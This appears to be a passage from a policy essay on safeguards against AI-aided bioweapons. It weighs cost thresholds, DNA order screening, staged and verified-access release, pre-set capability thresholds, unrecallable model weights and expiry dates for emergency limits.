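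The share of risk removed, *r*, is often as uncertain as the likelihood. If the safeguard removes only 5% of the risk instead of half, the threshold rises to 1 in 500. Measures also overlap. Once one safeguard has halved the risk, a second that costs the same and halves the remaining risk has a threshold of 1 in 2,500. Some measures may add risk, for example by driving users to a less careful company.

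Money is also a poor measure of millions of deaths, and many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. Someone who considers the disaster twice as bad as its dollar estimate should act when its probability reaches 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 5,000.

Governments may be able to begin before they settle all this. Mengesha and colleagues rated possible government responses to a range of AI crises and compared the priorities under several decision rules. One rule favoured measures that help in many situations without backfiring, and another considered only the worst cases. Getting institutions ready to act and arranging joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. The team rated only 13 of 65 responses, each at most twice, so the ranking itself deserves little weight.

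A flu pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Measures that work against several threats are therefore safer purchases, and their other benefits offset part of their cost. If a $100 million system for detecting outbreaks saves $60 million a year in natural epidemics, its protection against deliberate ones effectively costs $40 million. If it also halves the loss from a deliberate epidemic, the threshold probability for buying it falls to 1 in 12,500.

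### Measures that are easy to reverse and teach something

When credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, a decision-maker should expect to be wrong sometimes. Such mistakes do less harm when the measures chosen impose little burden, are easy to reverse and produce evidence.

| Response | Main cost | Ease of reversal | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | Users' privacy and investigators' time | Easy, though the records remain | How often people appear to attempt harm |
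| Staged release, starting with a few users | Most users wait | Easy while the developer still controls the model | How well the safeguards hold up in use |
| Access for verified users | Paperwork, especially for scientists outside well-known institutions | Fairly easy | Who needs the restricted abilities, and for what |
| Screening of DNA orders | Checks and delays for suppliers and customers | Harder once it is law | How often customers fail the checks |
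| Thresholds set in advance | Little until a model crosses one | Easy, which also makes them easy to weaken | How quickly models are approaching a danger |
| Review dates | Officials' time | Easy | Whether a measure still justifies its cost |

RAND, an American policy research organisation, combined several of these responses in an August 2026 report. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes the report's nine measures, which limit access to dangerous information, make materials harder to obtain, detect misuse and deter attackers. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Owens that scientists should build large biological datasets to cure diseases, but let only legitimate researchers use the parts most useful for weapons. Owens points out that such restrictions could slow scientific progress. Much biological data is now public, so any slowdown would affect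 the researchers who rely on it.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains why RAND wanted nine measures instead of one. The RAND team considered six kinds of attacker, from poorly resourced individuals to states with research nearly as advanced as America's. Lone attackers are hard to deter, but a lack of information or materials may stop them. States can usually get both, so governments have to deter them instead. The share of risk that a measure removes, *r*, is therefore an average across attackers. If lone attackers accounted for 60% of the risk, and a measure stopped half of them but no other attackers, *r* would be 30%.

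Screening of DNA orders shows the limits of a single measure. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Researchers found that AI software could design variants that the screening tools missed, and they helped fix the weakness. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reports that four common tools still missed an average of 3% of potentially dangerous sequences after the repair. The researchers gave control of their most sensitive data to an independent body that decides who may see it, a small example of access for verified users.

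Screening with a 3% miss rate may stop fewer than 97% of attacks. Guerra (2026) observes in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that some attackers do not need to buy DNA from a commercial supplier, and that others do not need AI. She supports screening because it hinders everyone else, and wants early outbreak detection as a further layer of defense.

Screening also works less well if only one country requires it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States. She reports that the industry supports a legal requirement, which is plausible for companies that already screen, since a law would impose the same cost on their competitors.

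### Policies that produce evidence

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that generate evidence as well as reduce harm. Developers would publish information about their testing, outside evaluators would check it, and the law would protect employees who reveal problems. The report also proposes a system for reporting harm that occurs after a model's release, because even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every bad outcome.

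A system for tracking misuse should include near misses, such as blocked requests and suspicious purchases, because one that records only actual harm would stay almost empty until the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center would require DNA suppliers to verify their customers and report those who fail the checks. Most of the customers reported will be harmless, but the reports could give researchers some evidence about how many people try to start an epidemic. According to ScholarPeer, RAND has suggested pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, which might reveal patterns that each would dismiss as noise on its own.

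### Thresholds set in advance

A government or developer can decide today what it will do if a model reaches a certain ability, without predicting when that will happen. The people who write the rule do not yet know which product it will delay. Lee (2026), in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, proposes such an "if-then" plan for specialised biological software, with a prepared response for each dangerous ability. Without such a plan, officials would start designing a response only after the danger had appeared.

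Mengesha and colleagues warn that people may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it. For example, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) asserted in July that language models can provide "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". A month later, Guerra told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Both statements could be right, because neither names a test. A usable threshold specifies the test, the result that triggers action, who runs the test and who must then act. Mengesha and colleagues add that governments need legal authority and staff in place well beforehand.

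A precise threshold can become obsolete as tests get easier for every model. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to be able to replace the measurement as well as the number. That flexibility is necessary, but it allows a company to move a threshold when its next model is about to cross it. To guard against this, an outside body could approve changes, or the old threshold could stay in force for any model already in testing.

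### Model weights cannot be recalled

Staged release depends on the developer being able to stop the release, which it cannot do after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. Critics can fairly argue that reversible measures offer little protection once dangerous weights are public.

An invented example shows how much the ability to stop can be worth. A model would bring $600 million in benefits each year. It would also add a yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster. That risk seems equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and researchers can find out within a year which is right.

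| Choice | Expected net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $0.95 billion |
| Study the model for a year, then publish the weights only if the risk is low | $2.66 billion |
| Offer the model online now, and withdraw it after a year if the risk is high | $2.75 billion |

Waiting is worth almost three times as much as publishing now because it preserves the chance to avoid nine years of high risk, even though the average benefit of publishing now exceeds the average harm. Offering the model online is worth slightly more than waiting because people benefit from it during the first year.

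The example leaves out the distinctive benefits of published weights, which let researchers examine a model closely and run it without sending private data to a company. It also assumes that nobody else will publish an equally capable model. If a rival is about to do so, a year's delay achieves much less, and protection has to come from measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as DNA screening and outbreak detection.

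ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's nine measures would take more than four years to build, and Guerra wants governments to start before the danger is undeniable. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, each year without a measure that would halve it adds $500 million to the expected loss. If a government waited for proof and then spent four years building the measure, those four years would add $2 billion to the expected loss.

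### Temporary limits tend to stay

People who distrust emergency measures raise the opposite objection, that governments rarely give up a power once they have it. Bommasani and colleagues provide some support for this, arguing from the history of the internet that early choices about a technology can shape it for a long time. The incentives also favour keeping a limit. Officials who lift it may be blamed for a later attack, but if they keep it, hardly anyone will blame them for a treatment that scientists never developed. A limit that stops people from using a model may also stop them from gathering the evidence that would show the limit is unnecessary.

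Some limits end quickly. The US government withdrew its export controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days, and Anthropic narrowed the model's biology filter within two months. But in both cases a large company was losing business and could either press for the change or make it itself. A few hundred academic virologists would have much less influence over a law that obstructed their work.

A review date helps only if it prompts action. The strongest version is an expiry date, after which the limit ends unless officials publish a new case for it. They can make that case by updating the threshold formula's figures for the likelihood, the share of risk removed and the cost. Officials should also review the limit early if agreed signs appear, such as a large trial that finds no benefit to novices or the publication of weights for an equally capable model.

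Automatic expiry is also risky, because a divided legislature may let a useful measure lapse. Hopkins lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles to DNA screening rules, and the same gridlock could prevent their renewal. Whether a measure expires by default should depend on which mistake would be harder to repair, ending it too soon or keeping it too long. A ban on publishing certain research should expire unless officials renew it, because they can quickly impose it again. A screening or outbreak detection system that took four years to build should continue unless a review finds that it no longer justifies its cost.
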